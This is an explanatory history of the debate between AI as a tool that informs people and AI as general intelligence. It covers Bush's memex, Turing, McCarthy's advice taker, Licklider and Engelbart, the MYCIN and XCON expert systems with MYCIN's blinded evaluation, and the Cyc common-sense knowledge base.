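# Search-engine-style assistants or general-purpose intelligence: the history of a debate about AI design

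## Two ideas of what an intelligent machine is for

Since the 1940s, people who design computers have disagreed about what an intelligent machine should do. Some have wanted a machine that finds knowledge and shows it to a person, who then decides what to do. Others have wanted a machine that can learn, reason and eventually carry out almost any task a person can. The first aim led to search engines and programs that advise professionals. The second gave the field of artificial intelligence (AI) its name and its most ambitious goal.

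Route planning shows the difference between software that advises and software that acts. A map program compares several ways to the airport, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver may follow it, ask for another or ignore it. A self-driving car may run much the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps to explain why he expected software that displays its conclusions to be safer than software that acts on them.

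### Four choices inside one question

"Search engine or general intelligence?" sounds like a single choice. It contains at least four, and a designer can settle each of them separately.

People can give a machine knowledge by writing facts and rules into a knowledge base, a store that a program can look things up in and reason with. An expert system, for example, advises on one narrow subject by applying rules that its builders took from human experts. A program can also learn what it needs from data. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment, and picks up a great deal about the world in the process. This knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What the model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up, is its parametric knowledge.

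Systems also differ in breadth. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with infections. People can use a general-purpose system for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would go further and match people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ over which tasks and which people. Breadth of subject is different from breadth of task. A web search engine, for example, covers nearly every subject but performs only one task.

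The map and the car also illustrate the choice between informing and acting. A tool AI works something out and shows it to a person, who decides and acts. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Writers on AI safety also use the term "oracle" for a very capable system that its builders restrict to answering questions. "Tool use" has a different meaning from "tool AI". It refers to a model calling other software, such as a browser, and a model that does this may well be an agent. Sometimes a system can switch between informing and acting with only a change of setting. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television, but, as Karnofsky pointed out, it could just as easily have displayed its leading candidate answers with a score beside each.

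A machine that informs people can show them sources or compose an answer. Retrieval means finding the stored documents or passages most relevant to a query. A traditional search engine does this and lists the results, while an answer engine returns an answer to the question. Readers have to do more work with a list of sources than with a composed answer, but they are better able to judge for themselves and don't have to trust the machine as much. Some systems do both, retrieving passages and then writing an answer from them with links attached.

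Six systems, spread over about fifty years, fall on these choices as follows.

| System | Origin of its knowledge | Breadth | Informs or acts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (medical expert system, 1970s) | Rules from specialists, written by hand | One subject | Informs a doctor | Composes advice; can display the rules behind it |
| Cyc (knowledge base of common sense, begun 1984) | Mostly written by hand | Many subjects | Informs people or other programs | Composes answers by logical inference |
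| Early Google (late 1990s) | Other people's web pages, ranked partly by the links among them | Many subjects, one task | Informs | Shows sources |
| IBM Watson (2011) | Stored text, plus scoring learned from past questions | Many subjects, one task | Informs; on the quiz show it also buzzed and bet | Composes a short answer |
| Chatbot without tools | Learned from text | Many subjects and tasks | Informs | Composes, from parametric knowledge |
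| Present-day agent | Learned from data, plus whatever it looks up | Many subjects and tasks | Acts | Composes, and can link to sources |

Early Google and the present-day agent come closest to the two popular pictures, and the other systems are mixtures. MYCIN and a chatbot have opposite origins and very different breadth, but both give a composed answer to a person who decides what to do with it. Someone who worries about machines that act would therefore need a separate argument to object to chatbots, and another to prefer hand-written rules.

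### A desk for the scientific record

During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of some six thousand American scientists as director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. As the war ended, his essay *As We May Think* (1945) proposed what they might do next. He thought scientists were publishing far more than they could ever find again. The world had lost Mendel's laws of genetics for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to extend it.

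Bush put much of the blame on indexing. A library files an item in one place, by letter or number, and a reader traces it down from class to subclass, then has to start again for the next item. Human memory instead works by association, with one thought bringing up another. Bush wanted a machine that could select items the same way.

Vannevar Bush's memex was to be a desk with screens, a keyboard and levers that would hold its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm. The important feature was a way to tie two items together. The owner would project both side by side and tap a key, and from then on could call up either item from the other. A series of ties made a trail, which the owner named and could run through years later.

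Bush's example is a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopaedia article and links it to a passage in a history. When he sees that the elasticity of the materials mattered, he branches off into physics textbooks and tables of constants, and he adds a page of his own analysis. Some years later, while discussing how people resist innovations with a friend, he calls up the trail, photographs it and gives the copy to the friend to add to his own memex.

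The memex never draws a conclusion. Its owner notices that elasticity matters and writes the analysis. Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute." On the four choices, the memex is an extreme case. It covers any subject, shows only sources and leaves every judgement to its owner.

But he counted formal logic as repetitive work rather than mature thought, and he imagined a device of electrical relays into which a user would put premises, turn a crank and receive conclusions. He argued that a machine could take over whenever thought "runs along an accepted groove", while people would still choose the data and the method. He did not say how much of thinking this covered. Over the next decade, a different group of researchers bet that all thinking could be made routine enough for a machine.

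### A machine to teach, or to tell

The British mathematician Alan Turing set the target for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The machine only answers questions, but the interrogator may ask about anything and would soon identify a program that knew only one subject. More broadly, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

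Turing also estimated how much work it would take to program such a machine by hand. He guessed that playing the game well would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would write roughly 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which would be enough if none of their work were discarded.

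Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then change it and try again. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led to them, and punishments would make it less likely to do so. Since these signals carry very little information, the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He warned that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine. He also allowed for hand-written knowledge, suggesting that the child machine might start with a complete system of logic and a memory filled with definitions and propositions.

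The field got its name a few years later from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their work would rest on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems so far reserved for humans, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. They thought slow computers were less of an obstacle than the fact that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the 1956 meeting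 as the birth of the field.

John McCarthy, the mathematician who organised it, proposed an "advice taker" in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958). People would improve this program by telling it things, much as they instruct one another. McCarthy ultimately wanted a program that learns from experience as effectively as humans do, but he held that a program can learn only what it is able to be told, so he started with a program that could take instruction. He and Turing both wanted a general thinking machine, but McCarthy preferred to write down what it should know, while Turing preferred to educate a nearly blank one.

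His worked example is a trip to the airport. The program receives facts in logical notation, among them:

- *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)* and *at(car, home)*;
- *at(home, county)* and *at(airport, county)*;
- *walkable(home)* and *drivable(county)*;
- *want(at(I, airport))*.

The program also receives rules. One is that a person can walk between two places inside a walkable area, and another gives the corresponding condition for driving. Others let the program chain steps, so that if walking to the car makes driving possible, and driving ends at the airport, then the two together lead from the desk to the airport. The program derives a plan from all this. The last of its sixteen premises is a rule for acting on the plan, roughly "if a sequence of steps is possible and leads to something wanted, then *do* the first step." The program concludes *do(go(desk, car, walking))*, and in McCarthy's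 design that conclusion starts the action.

Without that last premise, and with an instruction to print the plan, the advice taker would be a route planner, which is a tool rather than an agent. The actions McCarthy listed were modest, though: printing sentences, moving sentences between lists and starting the deduction again.

McCarthy acknowledged a harder problem. Sixteen premises are enough for the airport example, but a program with common sense would know many other facts and would have to pick out those sixteen. He proposed filing facts under the objects and goals they concern, and having the program look first under the particular goal and then under more general ones. He could not yet fully explain how this would work, and he had not started programming. The reasoning program thus faced the same difficulty Bush had described, selecting the right item from a large store.

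### Partnership, and how long it might last

By 1960 AI had produced some results, including a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) mentioned this program with respect, but argued for building computers that work in partnership with people in the meantime.

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting. Once he had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the understanding of speech, and no two of the experimenters had measured noise the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures before he could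 read off the answer in seconds. Licklider admitted that observing only himself gave limited evidence, but his observations did identify a kind of work that a machine could take over without being intelligent in Turing's sense.

Licklider proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and retrieve information. They might also evaluate suggested courses of action where the statistics allowed it. He saw this as more than an extension of the human arm or eye, because the machine would contribute to the thinking while it was going on. Computers at the time could not do this, and he illustrated the problem by asking readers to imagine directing a battle by formulating the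 problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer and waiting until next week for 47 seconds of calculation.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart examined the human side of such a partnership in more detail in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. He defined his subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He argued for improving the whole system of a trained person and that person's artifacts, language and methods. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness.

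Engelbart's illustration describes an architect at a screen three feet across, run by a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect cuts an excavation into a hillside, specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, and looks at the result from the road above. He checks whether sunlight off the windows could blind a driver, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect a strong glare onto the road between 6:00 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. He can store the finished design and his working notes on a tape that a builder or client can explore and annotate.

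Engelbart recommended building the first such system for computer programmers, so that each gain would help people make the next. The Dartmouth proposal had also sought self-improvement, but in the machine rather than in people working with machines.

Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to them to avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts. He made his case for partnership during the "fairly long interim" before then. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be intellectually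 the most creative and exciting in human history. He also qualified his rule that people would set the goals, writing that they would do so "at least in the early years".

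## The case for narrow expert systems

Licklider wanted computers to take over the routine part of thinking and leave the judgement to people. In the mid-1960s a group at Stanford University began to give computers some of the judgement too, though only in one small subject at a time. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist in the group, argued that a program's performance depends mainly on how much knowledge of its subject it contains, and much less on its general method of reasoning. This claim became known as the knowledge principle. If Feigenbaum was right, researchers would do better to choose a narrow subject and record what its experts know than to search for one powerful method for all problems.

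### What DENDRAL suggested

Feigenbaum came to this view through organic chemistry. He and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started the DENDRAL project to work out the structure of unknown molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. The same atoms can fit together in a vast number of ways, and a program that relied only on search would have to try them all. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to rule out most arrangements in advance, then predicted the data the rest should produce. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book by the team behind its successor, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

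By the early 1980s this idea had become part of the definition of the field. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues explained in *The Organization of Expert Systems* (1982) that people call such systems "knowledge based" because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use.

DENDRAL alone was not a clean test of the principle, because its builders had left much of the chemistry in the program's procedures, where it was hard to separate from the reasoning method. In their next project, Stanford researchers tried to put all the expertise in rules and keep those rules separate from the reasoning program.

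### How MYCIN reached its advice

MYCIN began in about 1972 as a collaboration between the medical student Edward Shortliffe, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen. They first wanted a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn about unsuitable antibiotics. This would have required data from three separate Stanford computers. It was easier to have a doctor type in the details, so they modelled the program on a specialist whom hospital doctors consult.

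Treating severe infections was a problem that suited expert systems. A laboratory may need a day or two to identify the bacterium, but the patient needs treatment sooner, so the doctor has to choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous possibilities.

MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is "gram-negative" (a reaction to a standard laboratory stain), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, as van Melle reported in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. The team later learned that Babylonian scribes had catalogued medical rules of the form "if these symptoms, then this outcome" by about 650 BC.

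The program reasoned backwards, from a question it needed to settle to the facts that would settle it:

1. It takes a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, and retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about it.
2. It discards any rule with a condition already known to be false.
3. It checks the conditions of each remaining rule in turn. If one depends on something unknown, finding that out becomes a new goal, and the program goes back to the first step.
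4. If no rule can supply the missing fact, it asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know either, it ignores the rule that needed the answer.

In one sample consultation, the patient was a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The laboratory had not identified the organism but had established that it was a gram-negative rod. After 50 or 60 questions, MYCIN listed four likely identities, including *E. coli*, and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that would cover all four. It also calculated a dose from the patient's weight: 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days.

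The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. In another of van Melle's examples, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. A first WHY displays a rule that uses the answer to judge whether the organism is a contaminant. A second shows that contamination helps determine whether the patient has a significant disease, and a third shows that this affects which organisms to treat. Typing HOW shows how the program reached an earlier conclusion. To answer these queries, the program simply moved up or down a list of the rules it had used.

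In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and non-experts are both more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Doctors had a particular reason to want explanations, since they remained legally responsible for the prescription. But MYCIN could show only the rule, not the biology that justified it. When the team tried to teach students from the same knowledge base, they found that the rules often skipped the steps between a symptom and a conclusion, and students could not build a coherent picture of medicine from them.

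### Arithmetic for doubtful rules

Medical rules are rarely certain, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each one, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far the evidence should move someone's belief in a conclusion. For evidence in favour, it is roughly the fraction of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis has a probability of 0.2, and a test result raises this to 0.6. The doubt was 0.8 and fell by 0.4, so the factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

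The program calculates certainty mainly through three operations. When a rule has several conditions, the program takes the lowest of their certainties and multiplies it by the strength of the rule. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *X* and *Y*, it combines them as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), so the second rule can remove only part of the doubt left by the first.

Suppose a rule of strength 0.7 has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The rule contributes its strength times the lowest certainty, or 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If another rule supports the same conclusion with 0.4, the total rises to 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

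MYCIN needed a different formula for contrary evidence, and its first one, which subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, worked poorly. Eight or nine supporting rules could push a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then drop it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. Around 1977, the team started dividing the result by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995 in the same case.

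A deeper problem was that the combining formula works properly only when the pieces of evidence are independent, as Heckerman (2016) explained in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. In his example, radio, television and a newspaper each report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report deserves a factor of 0.5, the formula raises belief from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875. If all three outlets copied the same source, there is only one piece of evidence, but the formula still gives 0.875.

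This mattered because the builders wanted each rule to stand alone, so that an expert could add or change one without studying the rest. Overlapping evidence made this impossible, and the rule writers had to look for overlaps and adjust the numbers by hand. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the team's book, reproduces their internal messages from 1976 about the problem. One member, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. She also feared that defining the numbers more precisely would only give experts elsewhere more to disagree with.

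In practice the exact numbers did not matter very much. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. This fits the knowledge principle, since the content of the rules mattered more than the method of weighing them. But the treatment may also have changed so little because one drug often works against many different bacteria. Rounding would have mattered more in a problem that required a single correct diagnosis. Shortliffe himself later came to favour networks grounded in probability theory, which can represent how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and he argued for them with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors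 to Belief Networks*.

### The blinded test

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections had encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a stricter test that the team designed on meningitis cases.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. MYCIN and eight people from Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other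 institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer was involved.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
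| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating of the ten prescribers, but it led the best individual specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten did not all perform equally well, not that MYCIN was better than the leading specialists, so the safest reading is that it matched them. The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable infection, but they did so by prescribing generously, giving two or three drugs in six of the ten cases when one or none would have been enough.

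Much of the shortfall in MYCIN's winning score of 65 per cent came from disagreement among the evaluators. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and four evaluators independently made the same choice. The other four preferred to start with two drugs and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, though they also reported less formal testing on several hundred others. The reliance on written summaries is at least as important a limitation, because someone had already examined each patient, ordered tests and decided what to record, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The study also measured whether experts approved of the advice, and nobody used it to treat a patient.

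Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance mainly to its knowledge. They thought its knowledge of meningitis was more comprehensive than most physicians', and rare diseases stayed in the program once someone had entered them. The team tested the role of knowledge more directly by removing the rules about infections and keeping the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN. With new rules, the same program could interpret lung-function tests or give advice on engineering, electronics and tax.

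One simple method of reasoning was enough for diagnosis, provided that somebody supplied the knowledge, but it worked less well on tasks that involved building something, such as a plan or a schedule. MYCIN's choice of drugs was a task of this kind because it had to satisfy several constraints at once, and the team wrote special procedures for it. The method of reasoning therefore mattered as well as the knowledge.

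### XCON goes to work

XCON showed that a narrow expert system could work in business, as MYCIN had shown in the laboratory. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as combinations of many optional parts. Sales staff often left out a cable or chose parts that did not fit together. XCON took an order, added what was missing and worked out where each component should go. It reasoned forwards from the order to a finished layout, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a goal.

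Digital began using XCON in 1980, and by 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders. Published estimates of its savings run from about $25 million to $40 million a year. Outsiders could not easily check these figures, because they depend on how many mistakes the company's staff would otherwise have made. Still, Digital relied on XCON in everyday operations for years, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a demonstration.

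The company also had to update the program as its products changed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers were changing roughly half of them every year. The changes became harder to make because a new rule could interact with thousands of others.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

If performance comes from knowledge, as the knowledge principle holds, someone has to collect new knowledge for every new subject. Feigenbaum called this work "knowledge engineering", and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN book, describes acquiring the knowledge as "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems".

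A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer, interviewed the expert, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on real cases. The expert then looked at the mistakes and suggested corrections. This review was essential because experts found it much easier to criticise a wrong answer than to state their knowledge in the abstract, and their first attempts at rules were often too general. When several experts used different concepts for the same subject, the team had no method for reconciling them, and the best solution they found was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

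The MYCIN team tried to reduce the work of turning expert knowledge into rules. Letting experts talk directly to the program worked only for simple subjects, and experts seemed to have less time to give as a subject grew more complex. The team also considered having the program read medical journals, but simplifying the articles for it took as much thought as writing the rules. They lacked the resources to try having MYCIN learn rules from cases, as later systems would. Much of what the specialists contributed was judgement they had built up in practice and never needed to put into words, though some government agencies that funded medical research apparently expected that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would be enough.

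### The edge of the subject

McCarthy, who had proposed the advice taker in 1958, thought that expert systems lacked a more basic ability, common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called them "brittle", meaning that people could not easily extend them beyond their original purpose and that they usually could not recognise when they had reached their limits.

McCarthy tested MYCIN by telling it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. Cholera kills through severe diarrhoea, which drains the body of fluid, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. On another occasion, McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and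 the program accepted the information.

McCarthy traced such failures to what the program could represent. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so it could not reason that a treatment was too slow to save a patient. A builder could add a rule about cholera and fluids, but only after someone noticed it was missing, and other gaps would remain.

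McCarthy's example is a weaker objection to MYCIN as a tool than it first appears. He accepted that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, and he thought the program worked reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limits. He was unsure how much common sense a program needed in such a narrow field. But if safety depends on the user's knowledge, the people who most need advice are the least protected. Cyc, a hand-written knowledge base begun in the same year, was an attempt to supply the common sense that such programs lacked.

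### Good advice that nobody used

The team planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978, a year before the favourable meningitis results were published, so nobody added later discoveries. McCarthy pointed out that scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and that the program answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response".

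*Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons for MYCIN's lack of use. The program ran on expensive research computers that hospitals did not have. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the knowledge base did. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. They also had to type in laboratory results that were already stored on other computers in the same building, because the team had never built the links that its first plan required. Most doctors preferred to telephone a specialist.

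The team had expected a program that solved an important problem well to spread by itself, a belief they later called naive. They applied the lesson to ONCOCIN, a program for managing cancer treatment. Doctors used a special keypad to enter data on a form they already used. In one version, the program commented only if the doctor's plan looked significantly worse than its own. The team reported that doctors were willing to use ONCOCIN. This suggests that MYCIN failed to reach the wards as much because of how it fit into doctors' working day as because of the quality of its rules.

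### The end of the boom, and what outlived it

XCON's success helped start a commercial boom in the early 1980s. Companies bought "shells", reasoning programs sold without rules, much like EMYCIN. Many also bought workstations designed to run LISP, the programming language used in most AI research. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary computers had become fast enough to do the same work for less money. Several suppliers failed over the next few years, and many companies abandoned projects that had cost too much to build or maintain.

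The hardware crash by itself is weak evidence about the value of expert systems. Cheaper computers removed one of the obstacles that had kept MYCIN out of hospitals. The harder problem was that each system covered only a narrow subject but needed a new round of interviews and permanent upkeep. Digital could justify the expense because it configured thousands of similar orders, but an organisation with a rarer or less costly problem often could not.

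Defenders of the approach reply that much of it survived under other names. Banks use written rules to screen loan applications, insurers use them to price policies, and tax programs lead people through a chain of questions similar to MYCIN's. Programmers now call many of these products "business rules" software. The products still keep the rules separate from the program that applies them, so staff can change a policy without rewriting the program.

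This is a fair reply, but it supports a smaller claim than Feigenbaum's. A bank's lending policy and a country's tax code are already written down, and the institutions that wrote them decide which answers are correct. The software therefore avoids most of the bottleneck that MYCIN's builders faced when they tried to record how a specialist recognises an unusual infection.

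## The case for one knowledge base of common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat left Stanford for a research consortium in Texas and set out to supply the common sense that McCarthy had found missing from expert systems. His project, Cyc, was to be a single knowledge base of things nearly everyone knows, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat thought that enough hand-written knowledge, entered once and shared by every program, would lead to a generally intelligent machine and not just to more specialized programs like MYCIN.

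Lenat didn't see a knowledge base of common sense as a rival to the idea of computers as assistants. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he described the goal as "mental amplification" and compared it to the way cars and microphones extend the body. Engelbart could have described his own goal in much the same way, though he had never proposed writing down common sense to achieve it.

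### Why breadth might matter

Lenat came to the idea after two of his programs eventually stopped making discoveries. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 with fleets that experienced players had jeered at. But Lenat went through its results every morning and deleted the bad ideas, and he credited himself with 60 per cent of the first win.

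People don't seem to get stuck in this way, and Lenat thought this was because they have so much else to draw on. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, developed this idea into the "breadth hypothesis", an extension of Feigenbaum's knowledge principle. As Lenat summarised it, to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects.

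Lenat liked to illustrate the need for general knowledge with a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles after someone entered "reddish spots" as a symptom. A program that could use the fact that cars are not alive would have avoided that mistake. To illustrate reasoning by analogy, he imagined a doctor who borrows from military strategy and encircles an infection with antibiotics.

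In the longer 1991 version of the paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and supposed that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control mechanism that researchers have yet to discover. If so, the main obstacle to general intelligence was entering a very large amount of data.

### Priming the pump

Lenat rejected the much easier approach of letting the program read, because he thought reading already depends on common sense, so a program without it couldn't read well enough to acquire it. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", *they* means the police. If *advocated* replaces *feared*, *they* means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to work out which group *they* means.

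Lenat's solution was to have people enter enough everyday knowledge by hand for the program to start understanding text, a stage he called priming the pump. The program would then learn by reading, with less and less help. Once it had caught up with what people had written, it would run its own experiments.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) expected to build the knowledge base "over the coming decade". They planned to start with about 400 encyclopaedia articles, one of each kind, and then to copy and edit these into 30,000 more. The team soon realised that an encyclopaedia was the wrong source to copy, because its writers leave out what they assume readers know, which was the knowledge the program lacked. For example, few people have ever written that cats can breathe, or that other people believe they can.

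So the staff began to look for what writers leave unsaid. For example, they would ask how someone reading "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows whose head it was. The reader can tell because horses have heads and barns don't. An employee would then state this fact as generally as possible (animals have heads) and add related facts: an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal.

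Good generalisations saved a lot of work. Stating that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of a hundred million statements. The team instead gave Cyc the biologists' classification and one rule, to assume that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

### One question, worked through

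Cyc stores its knowledge in a formal language called CycL. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives a small example of how the program reasons with it. The question is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

Six pieces of common sense bear on the question:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
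- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical notation, the first of these is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means "for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*." The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

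1. The program assumes the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that the parent is not smiling.
2. Daughters are children and people love their children, so this parent loves this girl.
3. The parent saw the girl take her first step, so the parent knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. That makes the parent happy, and happy people smile.
5. This contradicts the assumption in step 1, so the program rejects the assumption and concludes that the parent is smiling.

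Anyone who asks why can read the whole chain of reasoning and the origin of every rule in it. MYCIN's WHY command was similar, but it only covered infections.

The logic is sound, but each rule is true only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore called the result an argument rather than a proof, and acknowledged that a long chain of usually true steps can end in an error. If six rules each hold 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all six hold together only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and even at 99 per cent per step, all hundred would hold together only about 37 per cent of the time.

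Cyc originally used certainty factors like MYCIN's for such doubts. The team dropped them, except where real statistics existed. Lenat (1995), in a progress report also titled *CYC*, explained that the numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. In place of certainty factors, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. For example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but suppose that most residents of the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that he speaks Basque.

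### Contexts and shortcuts

A knowledge base that covers everything will contradict itself, because some statements are true only in some contexts. You can usually see another person's nose but not their heart. During heart surgery you can see the heart, and in total darkness you can see neither. Likewise, the statement that Jedi exist is true in *Star Wars* but false in the real world.

The team handled this by placing every assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The everyday context assumes that there is enough light and that people are awake and healthy. Cyc can move an assertion into another context, but it has to bring along any assumptions the two contexts don't share. Assertions therefore need to be consistent only within their own context. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, including some for periods, places, cultures and the beliefs of particular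 groups.

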